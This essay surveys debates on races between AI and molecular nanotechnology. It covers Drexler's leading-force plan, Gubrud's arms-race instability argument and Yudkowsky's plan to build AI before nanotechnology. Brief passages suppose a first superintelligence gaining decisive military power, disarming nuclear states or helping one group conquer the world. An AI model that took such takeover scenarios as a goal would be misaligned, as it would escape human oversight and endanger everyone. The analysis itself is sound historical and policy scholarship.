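# Race dynamics between transformative technologies such as AI and nanotechnology

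## Two kinds of technological race

Race dynamics are the pressures that competition puts on the development of a powerful and dangerous technology. Writing on the subject mainly concerns artificial intelligence and molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building large products atom by atom under the control of a program. People have worried about the two together since at least 1986, when the engineer K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a popular book about molecular machines that also considered the future of AI.

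"Race" has two senses here. A race between developers is a competition among firms, teams or states to reach the same technology first. For example, two companies are each about to release a new AI model, and each believes that another month of testing would let its rival take the market. The other sense concerns the order in which several powerful technologies arrive, and how that order changes the total risk. Suppose that chemists in one country are developing a new nerve agent while doctors in another, unaware of them, are developing a drug that happens to block it. The two groups are not competing, but the order in which they finish matters a great deal. If the drug comes first, the nerve agent will be only a nuisance, but if the agent comes first, it may do serious harm for years.

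The two kinds of race affect each other. Rivalry among developers directs money and talent, so it can decide which technology arrives first. If two states fear each other's nanotechnology, both will fund its development, and it may then overtake a protective technology that had no such funding. Beliefs about which technology will arrive first can also set developers racing. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) wanted a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he took that to be the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies. To speed up development, he proposed an open-source project with a commercial industry around it, in which many private firms would improve the AI for profit. He was in effect recommending competition among developers as a way to win the race between technologies, though he later added that the industry might prove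 unnecessary.

### Molecular nanotechnology, assemblers and grey goo

In ordinary chemistry, a chemist mixes molecules in bulk, and they collide and react wherever they can. In molecular nanotechnology, a machine called an assembler would instead hold a reactive fragment of a few atoms, press it against a chosen spot on the workpiece so that a bond forms there, and move on to the next spot. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, defines an assembler in its glossary, *Some terms used in discussing nanotechnology and other anticipated technologies*, as a general-purpose device that guides chemical reactions by positioning molecules. Living cells already contain something similar, the ribosome, which builds proteins by following instructions in the genes. Drexler took biology as proof that systems of molecular machines can make complicated things.

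Drexler quantified the idea in a technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that briefly studied the field, lists his figures. Each device would perform more than a million operations a second, and a system of devices would make a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, a little less than three hours. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, and one device performing a million operations a second would complete 10¹⁰ operations in 10,000 seconds. At one atom per operation, the job would need about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices working at once. No existing factory could make that many, so the machines would have to make more machines. In Drexler's figures, the production equipment doubles itself in under 10,000 seconds. If that rate held from the first device onward and nothing ran short, about 52 doublings would supply the required number in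 six days.

In the "grey goo" scenario, this doubling continues outside anyone's control and self-copying machines consume the biosphere. According to Open Philanthropy, Drexler holds that this could happen only by deliberate design. Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, has argued that someone will probably try it eventually, but both men think other dangers are more likely and will probably come sooner. Those dangers are largely military. A factory that can copy itself could let a small group, as well as a state, make new kinds of drones or centrifuges for enriching uranium quickly and cheaply, without much of an industrial base.

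So far grey goo has mainly harmed the reputation of nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute recalls in its history that scientists did not want to be blamed for building dangers they considered impossible. Drexler's later designs replaced the swarms of microscopic assemblers with a desktop factory about the size of a microwave oven, which was also more efficient. Some writers reserve the name "atomically precise manufacturing" for this later version. The distinction matters little for a race, because factories that can build more factories also multiply.

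Hardly any of the "nanotechnology" that governments fund is aimed at atomically precise manufacturing. The United States budget for 2015 gave more than $1.5 billion to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, but Open Philanthropy found no focused effort towards it in US research, only some relevant work with shorter-term goals. The word "nanotechnology" also covers nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes, which are useful but can't be programmed to build things such as drones. Open Philanthropy knew of no argument that nanotechnology in this everyday sense could cause a global catastrophe. Scientists have never agreed on whether atomically precise manufacturing is possible.

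### Superintelligence

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the cleverest people at nearly everything, including scientific invention, wisdom and social skill. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, because it was good at only one thing. The scientific community does not qualify either, because it is not a single intellect and you cannot hold a conversation with it.

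The idea that superintelligence might arrive abruptly goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described what he called an intelligence explosion. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can. Its successors would do the same, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Yudkowsky's "seed AI" would start this process as a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time. Bostrom thought that going from roughly human-level intelligence to superintelligence might take days rather than years.

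An obvious gap in the argument is that each improvement might be harder to find than the last, which could greatly slow the process. Even the people most excited by the idea disagreed about this. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) records that some transhumanists thought an explosion likely, while others expected no very sudden change from AI.

### The people who first put the two together

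Transhumanists favour using technology to go beyond present human limits. In the 1970s and 1980s they were scattered among small societies for life extension, cryonics, space colonies and the like. Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare the world for nanotechnology. Two years later Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy*. Their followers, the extropians, started an email list, which *The Politics of Transhumanism* dates to 1991. The economist Robin Hanson was a regular in these circles, as were Anders Sandberg and Hal Finney. Bostrom admits in his history that the quality of posts on such lists varied a great deal, but he thought the best were in some respects far ahead of anything in print.

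The singularitarians grew out of this milieu. The word had meant a person who thinks that technological progress will cause a "singularity", a break in human history beyond which the old patterns no longer hold. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky 2000) changed the definition to someone who works to bring about smarter-than-human intelligence and regards it as the way to a good future, which is the sense used from here on. That future had to be for everybody, so someone who hoped to become the first superhuman and leave the rest of humanity behind did not qualify. Singularitarians were also to count one another's successes as their own. People who really felt that way would have no reason to race each other, but nanotechnology would still have given them a reason to hurry.

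The Singularity Institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded in July 2000 to pursue the plan. The two camps were always close. The first post on Foresight's nanotechnology blog, which started in May of that year, announced a new version of a paper on how to build a seed AI.

They had good reason to consider the technologies together, since each seemed likely to speed up the development of the other. Drexler expected that automated design would be needed to work out which arrangements of atoms were worth making, and Bostrom listed mature molecular manufacturing among the technologies a superintelligence would probably develop. Molecular machinery could in turn greatly help AI research by providing much more powerful computers, which Drexler calculated could perform 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt. If the two technologies are linked, speeding up either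 one would bring both sooner, which makes it difficult to control which comes first.

The first owner of a nanofactory could make new weapons cheaply and quickly, which would give it an enormous military advantage. Bostrom thought that the first superintelligence might well have no rival, and that weapons it developed could probably disarm a nuclear state safely. Whoever developed either technology first might therefore be able to decide what happened with the other.

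Participants at the Foresight Institute's meetings regularly discussed whether AI or nanotechnology would come first. About twenty years after the institute's first conference in 1989, a writer on its site called this a "perennial question" and guessed that real AI would arrive in about a decade and real nanotechnology a decade after that. He presented the guess as a futurist's intuition and gave no calculation.

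### What makes a race dangerous

Many races do no harm, and some do a lot of good. A race between developers becomes dangerous when the first to finish wins a large prize, an accident would harm everyone, and developers can move faster by giving up safety.

If the market had room for both of the AI companies, each could run its extra month of tests and lose little. The delay matters because it could lose a company the prize for finishing first. Now suppose that a faulty model would damage only the company that released it. That company might still take the risk, but a cautious rival would be safe. When the harm falls on everyone, a developer who holds back bears the full loss from falling behind and is still exposed to a competitor's accident. This is why the people involved can all see the danger and still carry on.

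The trade-off between safety and speed is the least certain of the conditions, because safety measures do not always slow development. Bostrom worried that a well-meaning team might make a mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and checking for such mistakes must take time. Drexler recommended sealed laboratories for risky nanotechnology experiments, which would presumably slow the work down. But he also recommended assemblers that can make only approved products, and Foresight Institute's glossary describes these "limited assemblers" as faster, more efficient and harder to abuse than general-purpose ones. A developer might then choose the safe design out of self-interest, unless it wanted weapons that the safe design could not make.

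### The two technologies in late 2026

AI is currently far ahead of nanotechnology. It is a huge industry, its systems do a widening range of skilled work, and its leading companies release stronger models every few months. No assembler exists, and the nearest thing to one is a laboratory microscope with a chemical tool. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which is precise enough to work on single atoms, to place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on a silicon surface and build short carbon chains step by step. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), from the Ottawa company CBN Nano Technologies, reports adding carbon atoms to silicon and removing silicon atoms from it. These are real advances in the right sort of operation, but Drexler's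 kilogram calls for some 10¹⁵ devices doing this a million times a second, and Cowie and colleagues say that complete control over the placement and bonding of atoms is still a central challenge.

### Where people disagree

People who accept most of this have drawn very different conclusions. Some of the nanotechnology writers feared an arms race so unstable that it would end in nanowar, the large-scale military use of molecular nanotechnology. The singularitarians wanted to build AI before that could happen. Bostrom argued more cautiously for building AI first, saying that a superintelligence built with great care could help with later dangers. Differential technological development, a broader policy of the same kind, would speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. Others have favoured relinquishment, which means deliberately not developing a dangerous technology. Still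 others want the most responsible developer to win, while supporters of a policy now known as pacing want all developers to keep AI progress slow enough for safety work to keep up.

Much of this disagreement is about facts. If molecular nanotechnology can come only as a product of advanced AI, nobody can choose which arrives first, and the old argument for hurrying AI no longer holds. The disagreement also depends on how far competition drives developers to cut safety, and on whether rivals who would all prefer to go slower can agree to do so and check that the others comply. Some of it is about trust, since people who trust the leading developer tend to want it to win, while people who don't would like everyone to slow down.

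## The view that a nanotechnology arms race would be unstable

The argument that a nanotechnology arms race would end in war is mostly about speed. The United States and the Soviet Union watched each other's nuclear arsenals grow for decades and usually had time to respond, but two states with factories that copy themselves might have only days. Drexler made the argument in *Engines of Creation* with the Soviet Union in mind, and Mark Gubrud worked out the military side in much more detail in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). They agreed about the danger, but Drexler hoped that a well-intentioned group could get far enough ahead to escape it, while Gubrud doubted that anyone could.

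### Drexler's leading force

Drexler thought the machines could be dangerous by themselves, whether as grey goo or as AI systems able to out-think whole societies. But he also feared what governments would do with them. A government with assemblers could copy its existing weapons in better materials within days. Engineers can also design weapons for assemblers to build before any assembler exists, so the first state to make one might already have a stock of finished designs.

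Drexler was just as worried about what such a state would do to its own people. Governments have always needed people as workers, which gives people some power over them. With assemblers and advanced AI, a government could do without its population, and Drexler thought a totalitarian one might kill them. So it mattered a great deal to him who developed these technologies first.

Drexler argued against abandoning these technologies because if some researchers refuse to do the work, others will do it. In his view, a protest movement can stop research only where the public has power over the government, so the most it could achieve is to give the lead to a more repressive state. He saw some merit in unilateral nuclear disarmament, because nuclear weapons can't occupy a country and a disarmed people could still resist an invader. He saw no such hope for people facing an enemy with assemblers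 and AI.

A worldwide ban would avoid this problem, but he considered it almost impossible to negotiate or enforce. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes and fairly large plants, but biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as ordinary computing does to AI. Most of the steps are useful in themselves, so there is no obvious place to stop. Inspectors also could not hope to find every microscopic replicator or every copy of a program. This difficulty of detection is a strong objection to banning assemblers that already exist, but a weaker one to banning their development, since Gubrud expected development to take many teams and billions of dollars, which would be much harder to hide.

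Drexler also argued against a secret crash programme, because so many people would work on it for so long that the Soviet leadership would find out, and they might attack while they still could. He rejected a balance of power as well, because with these technologies "a lag of a single day could be fatal".

Drexler recommended that the democracies, which he thought were ahead in software and biotechnology, work together to stay ahead. He called whoever first develops assemblers the "leading force". Its lead had to be comfortable, since people who think they are losing a race may panic. The leading force would keep freely programmable assemblers inside sealed laboratories and give the public only limited ones. It might also destroy the records of how it made the first assemblers, to slow down imitators. Meanwhile, it would work on a permanent defence, the "active shield".

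An active shield would work somewhat like white blood cells, using small machines that automatically find and destroy dangerous replicators. The replicators would be much simpler to design than the shield, as a bacterium is much simpler than an immune system, so for a time the weapon would exist without the defence. Drexler wanted the leading force to stay ahead throughout this period. Engineers and hobbyists would pit attackers against defenders inside the sealed laboratories, and the leading force would then test the best defences in space. If automated engineering ran a million times faster than human engineers, it would do a million years' worth of design work in one year.

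Drexler took the survival of animals with immune systems as evidence that defence can succeed, though he admitted that failures have also been common. Failures do less harm in nature, because a species can survive the death of one animal whose immune system fails, whereas the failure of a shield around the whole biosphere might be irreversible.

A more serious problem is that the plan could have looked threatening to Moscow. Drexler wanted the leading force to appear harmless, through open institutions and an offer to let the Soviets take part. It would use shields that could not attack, such as a space defence that fires only at massed missiles, whichever side launched them. But he also expected the leading force to gain an overwhelming military advantage for a while. He thought it would probably use that advantage to stop its opponents from catching up if it doubted that it could win an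 arms race. A Soviet analyst who read this would have had a good reason to recommend attacking early. Drexler himself made the same objection to the secret programme.

He did consider developing the technology jointly with the Soviets. Verifying an arms control agreement would require each side's experts to inspect the other's laboratories constantly, and he pointed out that this would involve as close a relationship as cooperation. But sharing the technology would not be enough, because it could give both sides the weapons without giving either a shield against them.

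### How quickly a lead grows

Gubrud expected several states to get assemblers at about the same time, because the cost of getting them early would rise steeply with each year gained. Even a rich country that tried very hard would lead by only a few years. He then applied two tests from Cold War strategy. An arms race is stable if a state gains little by building faster, because its rival will match it. A crisis is stable if neither side gains much by moving first. Gubrud thought a confrontation between nanotechnology powers would fail both tests.

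He imagined mature assemblers that could copy themselves in about fifteen minutes. They would multiply for some hours, build more specialised machinery, and then use it to make weapons. The build-up might take as little as a day. A state that started one generation late, or about fifteen minutes, would have about half as many weapons as its rival.

More generally, if production capacity doubles every *T* days and one state starts *L* days before another, the ratio between their capacities is 2 raised to the power *L/T*. Phoenix told Open Philanthropy in 2014 that a factory able to copy itself in a day could become a billion factories in a month, given enough feedstock. At that rate, a five-day lead gives a ratio of 2⁵, or 32 to 1. With Gubrud's faster machine, the same lead gives 2⁴⁸⁰, a number of 145 digits, so some resource would run out before the ratio got that large.

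Energy could limit how fast self-copying factories multiply. Suppose two states each begin with a one-kilogram factory that copies itself daily, and one starts five days before the other. Suppose also that making a kilogram of machinery takes 10 kilowatt-hours, an arbitrary figure, and that each state can spare one gigawatt of electricity, about the output of a large power station. Then neither can add more than 2,400 tonnes a day.

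| Day | Early starter (tonnes) | Late starter (tonnes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.03 | 32 to 1 |
| 20 | 1,050 | 33 | 32 to 1 |
| 25 | 11,400 | 1,050 | 11 to 1 |
| 30 | 23,400 | 11,400 | 2 to 1 |
| 60 | 95,400 | 83,400 | 1.1 to 1 |

The early starter reaches its power limit on day 22. After that it grows by a fixed amount each day, and the late starter soon does the same. The gap stays at 12,000 tonnes but matters less as both grow. This helps the late starter only if it survives that long. The early starter can see that its advantage will be gone in a couple of weeks, so a limit on growth may increase the temptation to attack.

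Materials would set a similar limit. Gubrud expected early systems to be slower and to need special feedstocks and perhaps vats of fluid. In *Military Nanotechnology* (2006), the physicist Jürgen Altmann thought a build-up within hours or days was implausible while the technology was new, because people would still be learning to use it, but he could imagine one later. He also noted that weapons made with traditional metals would require deliveries of those metals.

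Design time could matter even more. If a new weapon takes six months to design and test, being five days late with the factories hardly matters. Drexler would answer that states can do the design work beforehand. They can do some of it, but designs that nobody has tried on real hardware often need a lot of fixing. The claim that a single day could be fatal therefore assumes a mature technology, plentiful supplies and weapon designs that work almost immediately. If any of these is missing, a lead would more likely have to be months or years long to be dangerous.

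### Why each side might strike first

Real governments would have to guess at their relative positions, which both states in the example could calculate exactly. If nothing ran short, the late starter would draw level on day 30 if its factories copied themselves in 20 hours instead of 24, and its rival might not find out in time. Gubrud expected such ignorance to be normal because the weapons would be secret and untested. Much of an arsenal might exist only as designs that a state could quickly turn into hardware, so counting its weapons would reveal little about its strength.

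A state that suspected its technology was inferior might start building in secret, and then feel it had to use its advantage before losing it. An established power might attack a newcomer because the newcomer was growing quickly. Each side would also want to capture samples of the other's hardware to study, and trying to do so could easily start a fight.

Gubrud thought the advantage of striking first would be clearest at sea and in orbit, where no border keeps the two forces apart. Missile submarines made the Cold War more stable because they were hard to find. He expected vast numbers of tiny sensors to make anything that large impossible to hide, and the two sides' machines to mingle throughout the oceans. If all of one side's machines attacked at the same moment, they could destroy many of the other's before any warning reached them. As the number of machines grew, each would be closer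 to an enemy, so an attack would take less time. Orbit would be worse, because some weapons there could act at nearly the speed of light. Building more weapons would therefore make both sides less secure, at least where their forces were this close together.

Altmann gave reasons to think small machines would be less formidable than this. They have little range and can't carry much, and destroying a ship or a bunker would still take a lot of explosive. But he also thought the machines might disarm a submarine without sinking it, by blocking its missile hatches.

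Nuclear weapons should discourage all of this, since no victory at sea is worth losing one's cities. Gubrud thought nanotechnology could eventually weaken this deterrent. Insect-sized devices could slip into missile bases and disable the weapons. Interceptors could become cheap enough to build in enormous numbers, and assembler-built machinery might dig shelters for an entire population within days. Altmann repeated most of these ideas but doubted the ones about interceptors and shelters. Gubrud also pointed out that a threatened nuclear power could build more bombs, perhaps millions if it had assemblers too, and that nanomachines are probably very sensitive to radiation. These factors might restore deterrence, but he thought the result would be far more terrifying than the Cold War and perhaps still unstable.

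Gubrud's main historical evidence was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, thirteen years after the first Soviet atomic test. Ballistic missiles had cut warning times to minutes, and military planners had to assume that a surprise attack might destroy their forces on the ground. The crisis came within a few accidents or bad decisions of nuclear war. But the superpowers avoided war and later accepted that neither could win one. The crisis is good evidence that rapid changes in weapons are dangerous, but not that the next such change must end in war. Gubrud concluded that a stable armed peace between nanotechnology powers "will not be possible". Most of his argument supports only his weaker claim that their confrontation could be unstable.

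### How much depends on machines that copy themselves

Grey goo, unlike an arms race, would require a machine that can replicate unaided in the open. In an explanation included in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology says such a machine would have to combine five capabilities in one small package, including the ability to move around. In the Kurzweil Library's *Worse Than Gray Goo*, Phoenix argues that an arms race is more to be feared than grey goo because weapons that people can control are easier to justify using.

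A desktop factory that copies itself is enough for arsenals to grow rapidly, even if people have to supply it with materials and power. When the Center publicised a nanofactory design, Phoenix's colleague Mike Treder said, "The factories can't run amok, but the people using them might" (Foresight Institute, *Nanofactory design study prompts concern*).

The incentive to strike first can arise without self-copying, whenever states have large numbers of weapons close together and the first to fire can destroy most of the other's. Ordinary automated factories could supply such weapons if they were cheap enough. Without rapid doubling, though, the build-up would take months or years, and a rival would have much longer to notice and respond.

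Gubrud thought that advanced AI might lead to the same situation even if assemblers proved unworkable. People limit how fast a country can design and make weapons, because they get tired, make mistakes and sometimes refuse to take part. If AI could replace them everywhere, from the mine to the general staff, military production could run by itself. Such a system could in principle reproduce all its own equipment, though much more slowly than assemblers could. He thought the worst case would be for both technologies to arrive together, or for nanotechnology to arrive after people knew how to build advanced AI. If assemblers came early, the world might have time to get used to them. His argument is therefore a reason to want nanotechnology before AI, although Yudkowsky later used the danger of nanowar as a reason to hurry AI.

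The Center's warnings also rely more on cheap manufacture than on replicators. Its list of eleven risks, reported in KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003), included an unstable arms race between two nations. Newswise's *Massive Manufacturing* argues that the race would be unstable because developing weapons would be cheaper, faster and easier to hide than in the nuclear arms race. In IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, Treder argued that countries able to make everything at home would no longer need each other's trade, and so would lose one of their reasons to keep the peace. He was particularly worried about China, whose economy then relied on more than $40 billion of foreign investment a year. Gubrud had also expected trade to decline, just as states began to quarrel over the newly accessible resources of space and the oceans.

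Cheap manufacture could also make some wars less likely. Umbrello and Baum (2018) counted help with nuclear disarmament among the benefits of atomically precise manufacturing, but listed its use by rogue actors as a military harm. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* suggests that the technology might be better at producing defensive weapons, or weapons that threaten humanity less than nuclear ones do. If defensive weapons improved faster than offensive ones, a state could respond to a rival's build-up without preparing to attack. Nobody can tell yet whether the technology would favour offensive or defensive weapons, because the designs don't exist.

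### Could the first to arrive dominate safely?

Drexler's plan needed the leading force to have an overwhelming advantage for a time. Gubrud agreed that a state with a large enough lead could disarm all its rivals, perhaps with few casualties, but he didn't believe that any state would have such a lead. Its rivals would be hurrying to catch up, and nuclear weapons would remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology was very refined. Even then, he doubted that politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear arsenal, or that the leaders of a democracy would start a war against a big country that hadn't provoked them.

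The replication example supports his doubts. A 32-to-1 advantage in machinery might well decide a conventional war, but against a nuclear power it matters more whether any warheads survive. The attacker would have to disable nearly every submarine, silo and bomber at about the same time, with weapons nobody had used in war. It could test parts of the plan beforehand, but never all of it. If it waited to build more weapons, the other side would use the time to catch up or hide more warheads. A safe victory would probably require a lead of years and very good information about where the enemy's weapons were.

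The first state to develop nanotechnology could perhaps dominate, but it would struggle to know beforehand that it could do so safely, and its rivals couldn't know that they were safe either. Gubrud thought the most compelling reason to expect an arms race was that states would fear a rival might gain a decisive lead, however unlikely that was, and would race to prevent it.

### A race among allies, and how to prevent one

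A nanotechnology arms race could be unstable even among allies. *Unbounding the Future* (1991), by Drexler, Christine Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, describes several ways that nanotechnology might arrive, without claiming to predict any of them. In one, from the chapter *Policy and Prospects*, Japan is isolated by trade disputes, builds the first molecular manipulator and keeps its methods secret. A French laboratory soon builds an assembler on different principles, and the United States follows a year later with Department of Defense funding. All three countries are formally or informally allied, and none seems especially hostile. But their strategists keep finding ways for whoever is ahead to disarm everyone else, and although defences look possible, they would take too long to build. The technology matures in secret military programmes whose unstated purpose is to strike first. The scenario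 ends with negotiators still trying to stop it.

In another scenario, the democracies outlaw nanotechnology when the first assemblers already exist. Governments keep developing it in secret because they can't be sure that others have stopped, and a few extremist groups do too. In the best scenario, the United States, Europe and Japan publish their basic research and work together, so each can see much of what the others are doing. They also withhold critical technologies from the remaining dictatorships. This might well prevent a race among the three, but it would give the excluded states a strong reason to start their own.

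Gubrud wanted a more inclusive arrangement, an integrated international security system that would be "in effect a single global regime". He believed this was the only way to avoid the war he feared. States would keep their local laws but give up some sovereignty, accept intrusive inspections and cooperate militarily. He proposed starting with a treaty against weapons in orbit, and settling who owns the resources of space and the sea before anyone can take them. He also thought inspectors could verify more than people assumed. They might never find every assembler, but they could check that no state was building huge quantities of weapons or the facilities to make them.

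That might work against slow build-ups. If a build-up took only a day, inspectors would need to be in place already, and other states would need to have decided how to respond to a violation. Treder and Phoenix, in *Small Machines, Big Choices*, accordingly treat how long development takes as a major variable in the risk. Phoenix thought some sort of international administration would probably be necessary, according to the Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003). An article carried by Nanotechnology Now urges the United States to start organising international regulation as soon as possible, because nobody knows when the technology will arrive and regulation will take a long time to set up.

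The most concrete proposals are by Altmann (2005), in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*. Preventive arms control means restricting a weapon before any army has it. He recommended limits in seven areas, and most of them concern military uses of nanotechnology that don't need assemblers at all:

- a ban on scattered sensors smaller than several centimetres;
- no small arms or ammunition without metal, and an updated treaty on conventional forces;
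- a ten-year moratorium on altering soldiers' bodies for non-medical purposes;
- a ban on armed autonomous systems or, failing that, a human decision before any weapon is released;
- a ban, with very few exceptions, on mobile machines smaller than 20 to 50 centimetres;
- a general ban on space weapons;
- stronger conventions against chemical and biological weapons.

The ban on small mobile machines would partly answer Drexler's point about inspection. If almost every such machine is illegal, an inspector who finds one doesn't have to work out what it is for. It would still be easy to hide one machine, but harder to hide enough of them to win a war. Altmann thought the United States would have to take a leading part, because it was spending four to ten times as much on nanotechnology as the rest of the world combined (apparently counting only military research). In a lecture abstract, he warned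 that assemblers could lead to a race in autonomous military production and to pressure to attack first. He thought preventing the misuse of such powerful technologies would eventually require very intense inspections and an international criminal law.

States would have to agree to all this while they were still on fairly good terms, because a serious crisis would tempt them to throw the inspectors out. But as Gubrud noted, the only natural supporters of arms control are people who fear war, and few people fear war in peaceful times.

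## The singularitarian plan to build AI before nanotechnology

Treaties of that kind take years to negotiate, and Yudkowsky didn't think the world had that long. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he advised fellow singularitarians to keep out of politics. He quoted a maxim he called Clemmensen's Law, according to which modest reforms would hardly affect when superhuman intelligence arrived, and radical ones would probably delay it by causing upheaval. He planned instead to build a seed AI before anyone developed nanotechnology.

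He defined winning as the existence of at least one superhuman mind with enough power to keep the world safe, and losing as an event that killed all intelligent life in the Solar System. He also counted a war with billions of deaths as at least a partial failure. AI seemed to him the best way to win, and nanotechnology seemed the most likely cause of a loss.

He relied mainly on other people's arguments for the danger itself, including Gubrud's about unstable arms races. He admitted that he found it hard to picture how war would come about, because he could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or what it could do at each. But he expected powerful organisations to rush into military uses, try to keep everyone else out, and then turn to blackmail or attack. He thought nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world if nobody intervened.

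### How he set the deadline

To estimate how much time was left, Yudkowsky gave each technology a "Current Rate No Singularity" date. This is the year it would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and none of the other technologies came first and sped it up. His date for AI, for example, assumes that nobody has computers built by nanotechnology.

He started his nanotechnology estimate from Drexler's prediction of 2015, which *Wired* had quoted in 1995. After adjusting for other experts' guesses and recent progress, he gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, and even odds by 2012. Reports of breakthroughs and large new investments then led him to move the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier. He estimated that AI would arrive in 2020 and uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, in 2040.

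Nanotechnology would therefore arrive about ten years before AI unless someone sped up AI development. He based his target of 2005 to 2010 on this gap. His figures also roughly indicate how much hurrying would have helped. The table assumes that nanotechnology was as likely to arrive before each of his ranges as after it, and interpolates linearly for the years in between. The last column shifts the whole estimate two years earlier.

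| Year AI arrives | Chance nanotechnology is first (even odds by 2012) | Chance nanotechnology is first (even odds by 2010) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 12% | 18% |
| 2010 | 37% | 50% |
| 2020 | about 98% | about 98% |

After the revision, even a project that met the 2010 target would have only a 50% chance of winning, which helps explain why he preferred 2005.

The plan also required that people be able to speed up AI. Yudkowsky thought they could, because AI was easy to invest in. Uploading was thirty years behind, and he thought its technologies were much harder to accelerate. Nanotechnology could have helped, but he had argued in 1999 that turning a person into the first superintelligence would take far more sophisticated nanotechnology than one man would need to destroy the world. He thought enhancing human brains would work best on children, who would then need time to grow up.

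He called this way of choosing between futures "navigation". In its simplest form, you multiply the value of each possible future by its probability under a given action, add up the results, and pick the action with the highest total. In his example, one action has a 30% chance of leading to nanowar and a 50% chance of leading to a Singularity, while another has a 20% chance of nanowar and a 45% chance of a Singularity. If a Singularity is worth 1, nanowar −*L*, and anything else 0, the first action scores 0.50 − 0.30*L* and the second scores 0.45 − 0.20*L*, so the second is better whenever *L* is greater than 0.5.

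Yudkowsky said he had never done the arithmetic. He thought it was enough to get the relative sizes right to within a factor of ten, and that if small changes to the estimates altered the advice, navigation was the wrong tool. The advice to hurry passes this test if one accepts his general picture, since shifting the arrival of nanotechnology by two years does not change it. It would fail if nanotechnology were many decades away, or if hurrying made the AI much more dangerous.

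### Crude weapons or a quick victory

Yudkowsky had argued about much of this on the Extropians' email list during 1999. In January another member, Billy Brown, sketched scenarios that depended on automated engineering, software that can design machines by itself. In one, automated engineering arrives well before nanotechnology and the result is doomsday. In another, the two develop together and lead to a very fast Singularity.

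Yudkowsky (1999) replied that he would reverse the outcomes. His reasoning seems to have been that if engineering software comes first, designs will be waiting for the first assembler, so its owner will have mature nanotechnology almost at once and could take over the world with little trouble. If the two develop together, nanotechnology will start out crude, and rivals will fight wars with half-finished weapons. He expected it to start out crude. This reasoning makes the disagreement between Drexler and Gubrud depend almost entirely on how much the first assembler can do in its first few weeks.

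Drexler had wanted the leading force in his plan to look harmless, but Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in the thread *Principle of Nonsuppression* that if Zyvex, a company trying to build assemblers, succeeded, he would want it to conquer the world immediately so that nobody else could get the technology. He thought somebody should have done the same with nuclear weapons. Another participant in the thread replied that, when he thought about the future, he was most scared of people who wanted to take over the world to protect themselves from "bad guys".

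Yudkowsky's idea of the main danger shifted over the year. In *Major Technologies*, posted on 5 January 1999, he named grey goo and a nuclear war provoked by the threat of nanotechnology as the most probable causes of death. He expected that researchers would naively publish their results and someone would misuse them. He suggested that researchers work in groups of three, take the best available lie-detector tests and keep the equipment on the Moon beside a nuclear weapon, though he thought the last of these unlikely to happen. Brown objected the same day that people at the Foresight Institute had already put a lot of thought into avoiding grey goo (quoted in Yudkowsky 1999, *Re: Major Technologies*). By the time of the *Plan*, Yudkowsky considered nanowar far more likely and far more deadly than grey goo.

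### What to do if nanotechnology came first

The *Plan* has a long section on losing the race. Yudkowsky thought the first priority then was to ensure that some people survived, probably in space stations, because he reasoned that if any intelligent life survived, someone would eventually write an AI. The stations would have to sustain life indefinitely, support a growing population, stay out of the line of fire, and be ready before military nanotechnology was. Since there might be very little time to build them, he wanted people to start on the designs beforehand.

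The fallback he thought most effective was to design a seed AI in advance for the enormously powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. The AI could be fairly stupid at first, because it would compensate by searching through far more possibilities. His example was Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov. He believed Deep Blue had examined two billion chess moves a second to Kasparov's two, though the true figure was nearer 200 million positions. With the AI already designed, the dangerous period would last only from the first assembler to the first suitable computer.

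In *Major Technologies*, he had already pointed out a serious difficulty with this idea. An AI designed for unlimited computing power would need months of debugging once the computers existed, and in that time someone would reduce the Earth to grey goo. Designing it in advance could shorten the delay, but the program would still have to work almost immediately on hardware nobody had used before.

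If nanotechnology arrived before AI, the singularitarians' fallback was to enhance a human brain in an emergency, probably by attaching tiny devices to individual neurons, until someone was intelligent enough to finish the AI or otherwise save the situation. But machines that work safely inside a living body are harder to make than weapons that work in the open air, so the weapons would probably arrive first. The group would therefore have to do the design work in advance, trust whoever controlled the technology, or cut corners on safety.

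He also planned for a nuclear war, which he thought would probably not kill everyone but would set civilisation back ten to fifty years. The race between AI and nanotechnology would then resume, and records of AI research stored somewhere likely to survive, perhaps in Australia, could give AI a better start the second time.

### Why singularitarians should not fight each other

If singularitarians raced each other, nanotechnology might arrive before any of them succeeded. Yudkowsky argued that people who preferred uploading to AI, because they thought minds of human origin would probably be nicer, shouldn't sabotage AI projects even if they were right. The fighting would make both kinds of Singularity less likely, and so make nanowar more likely.

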